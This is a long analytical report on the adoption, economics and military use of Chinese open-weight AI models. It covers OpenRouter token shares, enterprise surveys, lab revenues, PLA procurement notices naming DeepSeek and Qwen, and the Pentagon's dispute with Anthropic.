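OpenRouter has grown since then. It handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, or about 36 trillion a day, which is still less than the 40 trillion a day that Fireworks alone was handling in August. The two counts may overlap, because OpenRouter sends requests to outside hosts. Chu is wrong to describe OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in an October week as the output of AI models worldwide, because Fireworks alone would have processed 280 trillion in a week at its August rate.

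OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. A company that has settled on Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic or through a cloud provider, and has little need for a service whose main attraction is switching between models. OpenRouter's figures leave out model developers' own services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that people run on their own machines, as Yicai Global points out. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* reports that open-weight models had only 29% of tokens in June on a rival gateway run by Vercel. It also warns against treating one gateway as the whole market.

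The country figures are also based on the developer's location, so tokens from a DeepSeek model count as Chinese even when an American company hosts the model for a German customer.

### Chatbot use by country

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates DeepSeek's market share in the second half of 2025 at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It also estimates that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions, low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea.

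Korean developers were already turning to Qwen when Microsoft's figure for South Korea, taken alone, would have suggested that Chinese AI had failed there. The figure measures a chatbot's market share and does not show which models developers build on.

Microsoft attributes the pattern partly to restrictions on American AI services in some of the countries where DeepSeek does best. It also notes that DeepSeek's chatbot is free and needs no credit card, and that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it in Africa. Microsoft concludes that open-source AI can serve as a "geopolitical instrument" that extends Chinese influence to places where Western platforms cannot easily operate.

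Most of these explanations concern the free app, which DeepSeek could have offered without publishing any weights. People who use the app depend on DeepSeek just as users of a closed model depend on its developer. Publishing the weights helped make DeepSeek famous, and local companies can build on them, but the country figures are mainly evidence of a Chinese service's reach.

The estimates are also indirect. *AI Diffusion Technical Report* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft starts with anonymous data from its own products and then adjusts for people who use other devices, including phones. The estimates depend most on this adjustment in places where few people own a Windows computer, which includes much of Africa. Microsoft also has an interest in warnings about Chinese influence, because it sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek.

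A model can have a high share of a country's AI users and still be used by few people. In early 2026, 15.4% of working-age people in the Global South used AI, compared with 27.5% in the Global North, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). If one in ten people in a country used AI and a fifth of them used DeepSeek, 2% of the population would use DeepSeek.

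### The open share of all AI use

No one appears to have measured what share of the world's AI use, including closed apps such as ChatGPT, runs on open-weight models. The investor Tomasz Tunguz writes that open models "still represent a fraction of overall inference" but does not give a figure.

Open-weight models' share of AI use outside China depends on what one counts, but it is probably small when counted by users. Most people use AI through a chatbot, and DeepSeek, the best-known chatbot built on an open-weight model, had a low share in North America and Europe. American companies also seem to rely mostly on closed models. If Kostanyan is right, three suppliers handle about 88% of these companies' production use through APIs, the connections by which software calls a hosted model, leaving 12% for all others. These figures exclude models that companies run themselves.

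Measured in tokens, the open share could be much larger. Fireworks processed 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. This comparison overstates the relative use of open-weight models, because OpenAI's volume has probably grown since March and its API figure excludes ChatGPT. It still shows that a specialist host can operate on the same scale as a leading lab's API. Nobody can calculate the open share as a percentage, because token counts are missing for the big closed apps and for the many models running on private machines.

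The best available estimate is therefore rough. Open-weight models account for a minority of users outside China and an unknown share of tokens, though that share has grown quickly in 2026.

### From use to influence

The claim that open-weight models affect only how startups and companies adopt AI is too narrow if read literally, because scientists, hobbyists who publish derived models, and people in Minsk and Havana who talk to DeepSeek use them too. Someone who holds this view could accept that and still say that open-weight models affect who uses which AI, but not relations between states. Counts of use cannot test that version of the claim.

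These records are a poor measure of how many governments rely on open-weight models, because government use barely shows up in them. A defence ministry that installs a model on its own network adds one download and no tokens on OpenRouter, and it is unlikely to publish what it builds.

Wide use also gives the developer's country little leverage if users can easily leave. Programmers who rent a model through a gateway such as OpenRouter can often replace it by changing a line of code. In January 2025 Llama had 37% of the tokens that the leading open models handled on OpenRouter, but by August it had dropped out of the monthly top ten. A Xiaomi model released in December 2025 had 27% by the following January. Adapted models are harder to abandon. Llama still had about a tenth of new derived models in early 2026, months after it had left OpenRouter's top ten.

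Europe once had a position like China's. In January 2024, developers built 58% of new derived models on European originals, mostly from the French company Mistral. Two years later the figure was 4%. It is hard to name a government that changed its behaviour because developers depended on Mistral. China's lead may have more lasting effects, since far more people now use AI and Qwen has been the most popular base for much longer than Mistral was. But the European case suggests that a high share of derived models is not in itself political influence.

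Government decisions are better evidence of states responding to Chinese open-weight models than counts of derived models, such as the 864 Qwen derivatives that Korean developers published. Moon reports that South Korea this year dropped Naver Cloud from its programme to develop a national AI model because the company had used components from Qwen.

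## Surveys, revenue and prices among startups and enterprises

A count of tokens gives a cheap email summary the same weight as an expensive legal analysis. Surveys and bills are better measures of what companies value. They test the adoption claim most directly, but they also matter to the frontier claim, because American labs need revenue, or investors who expect it, to pay for training.

### The claim that 80% of startups use Chinese models

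The best-known figure about startups comes from a single remark by Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The Economist quoted him in August 2025 as saying there was an 80% chance that the startups he dealt with were using a Chinese open-source model. Interconnects' *On China's open source AI trajectory* cites the remark as evidence that most American startups begin with Chinese models.

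Casado later explained that he meant 80% of the startups that use open-source models, and that only 20% to 30% of new applicants to his firm use them. CIW's *US startups adopt Chinese AI models for performance and cost gains* multiplies the two figures to get 16% to 24% of all startups.

Even the corrected figure is one investor's impression of the companies that pitch to his firm. Casado also has an interest in the subject, since he led a16z's investment in the coding company Cursor, according to 20VC's *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), and he campaigns for more American investment in open models. The estimate is more than a year old and predates Kimi K3 and most of the growth in Chinese models' use, so the share could be much higher now.

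### Surveys of developers and companies

In the largest recent survey, more developers used open models than closed ones, but slightly more ran closed models in live products. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* covers 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to their applications in May 2026. Of these, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of the open-model users ran them in a live product, compared with 63% of the closed-model users. That is about 40% of all the developers surveyed for open models and 45% for closed ones.

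The gap between closed and open models is widest at large enterprises. Production rates for closed models rise from 54% at small businesses to 73% at large enterprises, while those for open models stay between 53% and 57% across all company sizes. Developers complain about deploying, scaling and maintaining open models, but seldom about their quality. SlashData infers that money and expertise do not solve these problems, since large enterprises have more of both. Another possibility is that lawyers and security staff at large companies veto Chinese models, which developers would not report as a technical difficulty.

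Over a third of the 100 senior executives in a16z's survey of large companies preferred closed models, according to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026). That share had grown steadily since March 2024. The executives cited the pace of improvement, a shortage of AI staff and, to the surprise of Wang and colleagues, data security. They also said that the full costs of open and closed models were converging. However, the sample was not random, and a majority may have preferred open models or had no preference. The survey excluded startups, which Wang and colleagues say often deploy adapted open models.

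Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, found a stronger preference for closed models in 2025. Its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed over 150 technical leaders at startups and enterprises. Closed models handled 87% of the enterprises' workloads, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. DeepSeek had 1% of enterprise use half a year after R1 made it famous. Later in 2025, the open share was 11%, down from an earlier 19%, a fall that Aigazine links to the lack of major new Llama models.

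*Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) uses payment records from Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, so its figures don't depend on what executives remember or choose to say. In July 2026, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that bought any AI paid a platform for access to open-source and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. Anthropic's market share in July was 43.5% and OpenAI's was 39.7%, and both had grown. The 6.1% excludes companies that get open models from a big cloud provider, run them on their own machines, or buy a product built on one.

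| Source | Date | Sample | Sponsor's interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData | May 2026 | 1,494 developers | Mozilla, a partner, campaigns for open software | 79% use open models, 71% closed |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2026 | 100 executives at large companies | a16z invests in OpenAI | Over a third prefer closed models |
| Tully and colleagues | July 2025 | Over 150 technical leaders | Menlo invests in Anthropic | 87% of enterprise workloads on closed models |
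| Ramp, in Nolan | July 2026 | Ramp's customers that buy AI | Sells expense services | 6.1% pay a platform for open models |

The results differ so much mainly because the questions were different. A developer who uses an open model for one small feature counts fully in SlashData's 79% but may hardly affect a measure of workloads or spending. Together, the sources suggest that most developers have tried open models, while large companies still devote most of their AI work and spending to closed ones.

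### Nagle and Yue on why companies use open models so little

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) examined why companies keep paying for closed models when open ones cost so much less. They collected daily figures for each model on OpenRouter from May to September 2025 and estimated revenue by multiplying tokens by the lowest price any host charged. They matched the models to test scores from Artificial Analysis and LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

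Closed models had about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue, although open models cost about a sixth as much on average. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on the science test GPQA. They took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed model on that test in the first half of 2024, and 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

To separate openness from price and quality, Nagle and Yue fitted this equation to usage in July 2025:

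log(tokens) = a × log(price) + b × (test scores) + c × (open or closed) + error

The coefficient c measures how usage differs between an open and a closed model with the same price and scores. Estimates range from −1.0 to −2.1, depending on which scores and controls the equation includes. Because the equation uses logarithms, the open model would get 63% to 88% less usage than the closed one (e^−1.0 to e^−2.1 times as much). Some of these estimates are not statistically significant. They also cannot establish that openness itself puts customers off, since most famous brands and established suppliers are closed.

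Nagle and Yue then simulated what companies would save by switching to open models. For each closed model in each of 14 weeks, they looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored better on a given test, and moved all the usage to it. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, scored 75% on GPQA, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and cost $0.18 per million input tokens instead of $2.00. Such switches would have cut spending on OpenRouter by 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%. Applying the median to a market of $35.1 billion, an estimate based on Menlo's survey, gives savings of $24.8 billion in 2025. Using other estimates of the market's size gives savings of up to $48.3 billion.

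These totals are rough, because OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market. Nagle and Yue argue that its customers are unusually willing to try open models, so companies elsewhere probably miss out on even more savings. But they compared prices per token, and models differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. An open model that charges a sixth as much per token but uses three times as many tokens costs half as much per task. The simulation also assumes that closed labs would not change their prices while losing most of their customers.

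Part of the saving has little to do with openness, because many popular closed models were old and companies could also have saved money by moving to newer closed ones. When Nagle and Yue conversely estimated the effect of moving everyone off open models, the cost to the whole market was only $350 million to $1.23 billion, because cheap closed substitutes often existed. By that measure, open models' direct contribution to the economy in 2025 was small. The estimate excludes adapted models and any pressure that open models put on the prices of closed ones.

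Companies may have good reasons not to switch to open models, including some that test scores do not measure. A closed model may be safer or more reliable in daily use. Engineers may have spent months tailoring instructions to one model, and a large supplier is easier to hold liable when something goes wrong. Other companies may not know about the alternatives, or may choose a famous brand because nobody will blame them for that choice. Some people Nagle and Yue spoke to wrongly feared that foreign operatives could intercept queries to a Chinese model even when it ran locally.

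Nagle and Yue could not tell which reasons matter most. The difficulties that developers described in SlashData's survey explain little here, because companies that use OpenRouter have someone else run the servers. Habit is a more likely cause, since only 11% of the teams in Menlo's survey had changed supplier in the past year.

Whatever held these customers back has since weakened, at least on OpenRouter. Open models' share of its tokens rose from about 20% in the 2025 study to 78% by November 2026, and their share of spending rose from about 4% to slightly over a quarter. Closed models still receive most of the spending because some customers will pay far more per token for them. Anthropic had about 12% of OpenRouter's tokens but roughly half of the spending, according to Fortune (2026).

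### Revenue at Anthropic and the Chinese labs

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). No Chinese developer of open-weight models has revenue close to that. The table draws on LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* for Z.ai and MiniMax, on Stanciuc's *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months* (2026) for Moonshot, and on Nolan for DeepSeek.

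| Company | Reported figure | Approximate annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17 billion, July to September 2026 | $68 billion |
| Z.ai | Annual rate given for August 2026 | $1.6 billion |
| MiniMax | Annual rate given for August 2026 | Over $800 million |
| Moonshot | Annual rate given for June 2026 | $300 million |
| DeepSeek | $71 million, January to July 2026 | $120 million |

The four Chinese companies together earned about $2.8 billion a year at these rates, or 4% of Anthropic's rate. Anthropic would have earned as much in less than ten hours as DeepSeek did in seven months. Alibaba does not appear to publish a separate figure for Qwen.

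The annual revenue rates reported for the Chinese companies are uncertain. They are usually labelled "ARR", which LatePost says can mean either subscription income that renews every year or all recent income projected over a year. Z.ai and MiniMax have not said clearly which they use. Z.ai's revenue for the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, or about $140 million. At an annual rate of $1.6 billion, it would have earned almost that much in August alone. Sales may have risen very quickly after GLM-5.2 came out in June, or the rate may include money that Z.ai had not yet received. Moonshot's figure is probably too low now because it predates the launch of Kimi K3, which Moonshot's president said had multiplied recurring income from businesses.

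A developer's revenue also understates the value of its open models, because outside hosts keep the fees they charge and users keep the savings. Revenue is a better guide to who can pay for the next model. A lab that earns $68 billion a year can pay for training runs that a lab earning $300 million can afford only with outside funding.

### How developers earn money from open releases

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to model how developers decide how open to make their models and how others decide which model to build on. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must be counting on later returns.

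A developer can sell access to a model that it also gives away. Nolan reports that DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9%, so serving customers used up about 17 cents of each dollar they paid. The company still lost 715 million yuan, or about $106 million, in the first seven months of 2026. Fortune describes an accusation that China is "dumping" cheap models on the United States to drive American labs out of business. Dumping usually means selling below cost. DeepSeek charged almost six times the direct cost of serving its API customers, but its total income did not cover all its spending.

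Developers can also charge the companies that host their models. Florian Brand notes in Lambert's *Open models recap* that Moonshot made no promises about Kimi K3's licence when it announced the model. By late August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on their clouds. According to Nolan, the companies had yet to agree on the split, access to data or how Moonshot would check token counts. A fully permissive licence would let a cloud provider host K3 without paying Moonshot, so Moonshot can ask for such a share only if K3's licence restricts large hosts or if the providers want its help enough to pay for it.

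Such deals would strengthen the broad view. A Chinese lab earns nothing when an American company downloads its model, but a 30% share of the providers' revenue would let it profit from American use. If the three providers earned $1 billion a year from K3, Moonshot would receive $300 million, as much as its annualized revenue in June. The contract would also give Moonshot some leverage over the providers, although Washington could forbid them to sign it.

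For now, investors supply much more money than customers do. Moonshot raised over $2 billion in May from backers including the state-owned operator China Mobile, and then filed to raise about $3 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). Shareholders may want more restrictive licences. Brand notes that MiniMax, which is already listed, has repeatedly tightened its own.

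### Products built on Kimi and Qwen

Some well-known American products now run on Chinese models. Cursor built Composer 2, the model behind its coding assistant, on one of Moonshot's Kimi models. Asia Times reports that Cognition, another coding company, built its SWE-1.5 model on a Chinese one and that Airbnb uses Qwen for customer service.

The legal software company Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3. Harvey says Tenet beats K3, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, Nolan reports. The comparison is Harvey's own and covers only law, but it suggests that a specialist can adapt an open model to beat the best public closed models in its field. Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen to review documents, work it used to give to Claude. Both cases fit the claim that open models affect only how companies adopt AI, but Thomson Reuters's switch also took work directly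 from an American frontier lab.

These companies depend on China less than customers of a closed Chinese service would. Harvey keeps its adapted copy of K3 whatever Moonshot does next, and its legal data and training methods would work with another base model. Harvey has switched models before, having built its earlier products on closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

How much American companies still rely on Chinese open models depends on what else is available. In January 2026 the coding company Sourcegraph reported that every competitive open coding model it had tested came from a Chinese lab, according to a16z's *From Code Search to AI Agents* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has since given American companies an alternative. It is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, so losing access to new Chinese models altogether would set these companies back by roughly three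 months, as long as American developers keep publishing open models.

Open models also let such companies avoid relying on suppliers that compete with them. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding agents, so without an open model Cursor would have to buy its most important component from its rivals. Cursor's greater political risk may come from the US government, which has considered banning American companies from using Chinese models.

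### Price cuts and the best model for the money

Open models can affect a whole economy most directly by making AI cheaper for everyone, including customers who never use them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80%. Even after the cut, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored one point lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, cost 60% less per task, according to Fortune. At Luna's old price, it would have cost 92% less.

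The timing suggests that Chinese competition contributed to OpenAI's price cut, but OpenAI also competes with Google and Anthropic, and better chips and software lower its costs. The 2025 evidence that cheap open models hold down the prices of closed ones is weak. Nagle and Yue thought they probably did, but prices within each model family hardly moved in their data.

By October 2026, closed labs seemed to have regained the lead in capability for the price. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) identifies the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets per task, from 1% to 300% of GPT-5's cost. On October 31, an open-weight model was the best choice at only 3% of these budgets, down from 41% in June. Village attributes most of the change to two OpenAI releases, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, and suggests that closed labs can distil their best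 models into cheap ones within weeks and may run models more cheaply because of their scale.

Village sells a data tool that customers can use inside Claude and ChatGPT, and the article advertises it. Village also tested how much the result depends on its choices. Extending the range to between 0.3% and 1,000% of GPT-5's cost raises the open share to 16%. Almost all of the increase must come from budgets below 1%, where Village says tiny open models still win. The scores come from public benchmarks, which tend to make open-weight models look better than they are, so using them probably did not help the closed models.

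However, the measure exaggerates small differences, because a model that is almost as good as the winner at every price gets a share of zero. Village also used the prices that outside hosts charge, which are a poor guide to costs for a company with its own hardware. The open share changes quickly too, from 7% in June 2025 to 52% that September and 30% by the end of the year. The October result may already be out of date, since it came before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and before Ergo existed.

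Customers on OpenRouter did not follow Village's ranking, since open models still processed most of the tokens there three weeks later. Nagle and Yue found roughly the opposite in 2025, when customers kept using closed models even though open ones were cheaper and performed better. In both cases, price and test scores alone do not predict which models people use. Companies may now be slow to leave open models, as they were to adopt them.

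Lower AI prices matter more to national economies if they lead more firms to use AI than if they only move money from labs to their customers. Even the full $24.8 billion in savings would have been less than 5% of the $520 billion that Nagle and Yue cite as expected AI infrastructure spending for 2025.

### Stock markets after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3

Investors have twice reacted as if open models threatened American AI companies. DeepSeek R1 erased $1 trillion from American markets in January 2025, according to The Economist's *China is having another AI moment* (2026). Nvidia's shares fell by as much as 17%, and the Nasdaq lost 3.1% in a day. Investors had learned that DeepSeek built the model for a fraction of the usual cost, according to Fortune (2025), and cheaper training might have meant fewer chip sales.

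*China’s Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 "sent global tech stocks reeling". A week after the launch, shares in SpaceX, which owns an AI lab, were 15% below their IPO price, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). K3 may have had little to do with this, because investors were already losing enthusiasm for SpaceX's AI business. Shares in MiniMax and Z.ai also fell, which suggests that investors saw K3 as a threat to other Chinese labs too.

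The fears about chip sales after R1 proved wrong. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double the figure a year earlier. Open models need chips too, and Kimi K3 needs a great many. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic, four months after K3, raised about $81 billion in the largest public offering on record and ended its first day of trading worth roughly $1.75 trillion. In September, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai were together worth about $190 billion, according to China Money Network.

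### Whether open models threaten the funding of frontier training

If cheap models took enough business from American labs, the labs might have to train less, and the lost business would then have a military effect. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes labs that spend heavily on each model, only for competitors to catch up soon after. An investor told Axios that open-source models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries.

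Some evidence suggests that customers resist the highest prices. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens that Ramp's customers bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending on its models. Nolan reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, concludes that Fable 5's price has reached the limit of what businesses will pay. This counts against Lambert's expectation that users of coding agents will keep paying much more for better models. But Fable 5 had been on sale for less than two months, after an interruption by the US government, and the customers who avoided it mostly bought cheaper models from Anthropic itself.

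The revenue figures are the best evidence against the claim that open models threaten closed labs. Anthropic's sales grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, during the months when Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 came out. Kharazian finds that the growth of open models has not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Even if open models came to handle 95% of queries, as the investor predicts, the rest could be worth a great deal, since Anthropic received half of the spending on OpenRouter while processing an eighth of the tokens.

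Anthropic's growth did slow from 144% in the previous quarter, and it made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power. OpenAI may be doing less well, judging by Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026), but competition from Anthropic could explain that as easily as competition from open models.

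The labs are more vulnerable to slower growth than their current revenue suggests. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can afford this only if sales keep rising quickly or investors keep believing they will. Open models could therefore lead American labs to train less, even without taking any of their existing customers, by holding prices down enough to make that growth look unlikely. By December 2026 there was no public sign that any lab was training less for this reason.

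A sharp fall in AI investment would also hurt the wider American economy, though perhaps less than the size of the boom implies. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effects of the rising stock market.

If Chinese labs rely on distillation, Artzi argues, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". If American labs spent less on new models, Chinese labs would have less to copy. Open models would then have weakened the American lead, but they would also improve more slowly unless Chinese labs or their government paid for the research.

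## Evidence from armed forces and intelligence services

Armed forces rarely disclose which AI models they use, so most of the evidence is indirect. A procurement notice shows only that a military office wanted to buy something, while a contract award shows that the office hired a supplier. Research papers and patents show that somebody tried an idea or at least proposed it. Official statements are reliable about which companies may supply a military but vague about how soldiers use the products. Press reports based on unnamed officials give the most direct evidence of real operations, but outsiders can seldom check them.

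### Chinese military researchers and Llama

The first well-documented case of military researchers adapting an open-weight language model is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers built from an American model to answer military questions and analyse public sources. They published a paper on it in June 2024. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

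*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that the team built ChatBIT from a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another small Llama-based model, on two standard scores that measure how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. It also correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory when Vicuna did not. These are modest achievements, and the scores are weak evidence of whether an intelligence officer would find the model useful.

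OODAloop notes that the researchers did not specify whether ChatBIT had entered service. However, *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024), a commentary from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as deployed.

Engineers at two state-owned arms makers tried Llama 2 in simulations. At the aircraft maker AVIC, the model chose the overall strategy for jamming an enemy radar, while simpler software reacted from moment to moment. The combination raised scores in the simulation by about 25 to 31%. At Norinco, researchers used Llama 2 to make the simulated troops in training exercises behave more realistically.

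Daily Maverick (2024) reported that Llama's licence prohibited military use. The ban did not stop the Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT, but American contractors had to respect it. Days after the ChatBIT story broke, Meta offered Llama to the US military and its suppliers. According to Fortune (2024), Oracle was adapting it to summarise aircraft maintenance documents, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code.

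Llama probably did not make the PLA much stronger. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that the 13-billion-parameter version was not very capable and that DeepSeek's V2.5 already rivalled a much larger Llama model. It was more worried that Meta would keep publishing better models until China could "leap-frog to the state of the art overnight". But Chinese labs soon published the better open-weight models themselves, and the PLA began asking for those.

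### Tenders that name DeepSeek and Qwen

In February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Norinco unveiled the P60, a military vehicle powered by DeepSeek's model. Norinco said the vehicle could carry out combat-support tasks by itself at 50 km/h. A Reuters review of hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records, published in the Taipei Times (2025), found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen.

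Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found "dozens" of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek. They appeared on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day, but few of those can have anything to do with AI, so the PLA's AI-related contract awards are a better comparison. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, collected 2,857 such awards published in 2023 and 2024, or about 700 every six months. If the pace stayed similar, DeepSeek featured in a noticeable minority of the PLA's published AI purchases. The comparison is rough because one notice does not always lead to one award.

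In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick draw on thousands of AI-related PLA documents from the three years to April 2026, but they do not say how many name a language model. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the military notices cited in that report.

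| Date of notice | What the PLA wanted | Models named | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models for an office network, open to local adaptation | GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A training range for cyber personnel | DeepSeek and others | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | 16 Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B | McFaul and Bresnick |
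| August 2025 | Translation, document drafting, flight path analysis and image comparison | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | DeepSeek, Qwen | IANS |
| May 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |

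Much of this is office work that any large organisation might give to a language model, but McFaul and Bresnick also describe a request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles, and another for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The cyber range had to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice that is dated July 10 but contains the same two phrases, so the two studies may be describing one project.

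These models can combine American and Chinese work. The 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek published alongside R1 was a version of Meta's Llama, further trained on R1's answers. If the laboratory meant this model when it requested H100 chips, it was planning to run an American open-weight model, adapted by a Chinese company, on American chips that the US government had forbidden Nvidia to sell to China.

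There is less evidence of finished systems. Private companies won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Cheung and Lau found, so the PLA is buying products as well as considering them. But Reuters could not determine whether all the products in the documents existed, and the House committees identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

Chinese researchers make bolder claims. A team at Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the comparison is odd because it allows human planners only 17 seconds per scenario. The system would have assessed more than 200 scenarios a second, so either many copies of the model ran at once or ordinary simulation software did most of the assessment.

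Other Chinese military authors are sceptical. According to Cheung and Lau, experts at an army academy considered R1 too big for small unmanned vehicles. They thought the more compact V3 was a better fit, but that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes recommended over-aggressive choices of target. Evaluators at defence institutes complained of irregular delays and of tests too small to be statistically convincing. These specialists have no reason to flatter DeepSeek, which makes their criticisms more credible than its contractors' marketing, but the models they criticised are now nearly two years old.

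### Whether publication helps the Chinese military

The PLA's use of DeepSeek is weak evidence that open release strengthened China, because the Chinese government could presumably get Chinese companies' models even if they were never published. McFaul and Bresnick want tighter limits on chip exports because they argue that Chinese companies, not the state, build the country's best models, so anything that slows the companies will slow the PLA. Their argument would apply equally to closed models.

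Publishing a model's weights does speed up its military use. CSET identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one AI-related PLA contract in 2023 and 2024. Any of them can now build on DeepSeek or Qwen without negotiating with the developer, and so can a university team with a few chips. The PLA office that wanted four companies' models on a network without internet access could download them. With closed models, it would have needed an agreement with each company, and each would have learned something about the project. Beijing could force companies to make such agreements, but not for every small contractor within weeks of a release.

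A direct relationship with a lab could give the PLA more than it gets from published models, such as unreleased models or help removing safeguards. The House committees report that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which they understand to handle electronic spying, visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu (Z.ai) several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If the channel exists, the PLA may depend less on Z.ai's published models than the notices suggest.

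Chinese military researchers have also used closed American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents on distillation. In one of them, researchers at PLA Unit 96941 wanted help with sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and trained on them a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. Reuters calls the unit an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's missiles.

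This case supports part of each view. The skill came from a closed model, then among the best, but the unit could use it for secret work only by transferring it to a model of its own. Closing a model does not stop a foreign military from acquiring its abilities if the military can still query it. The papers appear a year or two after the work they describe, as Cheung notes, so they mostly concern models from 2023 and 2024. The security company Recorded Future (2025) had already concluded that the PLA and China's defence industry had "very likely" used both open and proprietary models, some of them foreign, to build intelligence tools.

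### American forces and the dispute with Anthropic

The public record of the US military's use of AI mainly concerns closed models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that American forces had used Claude, through the data company Palantir, in the January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Journal later reported that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran that began on February 28.

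By then the Pentagon and Anthropic were in open conflict. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which follows the appeals court's opinion. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on February 26.

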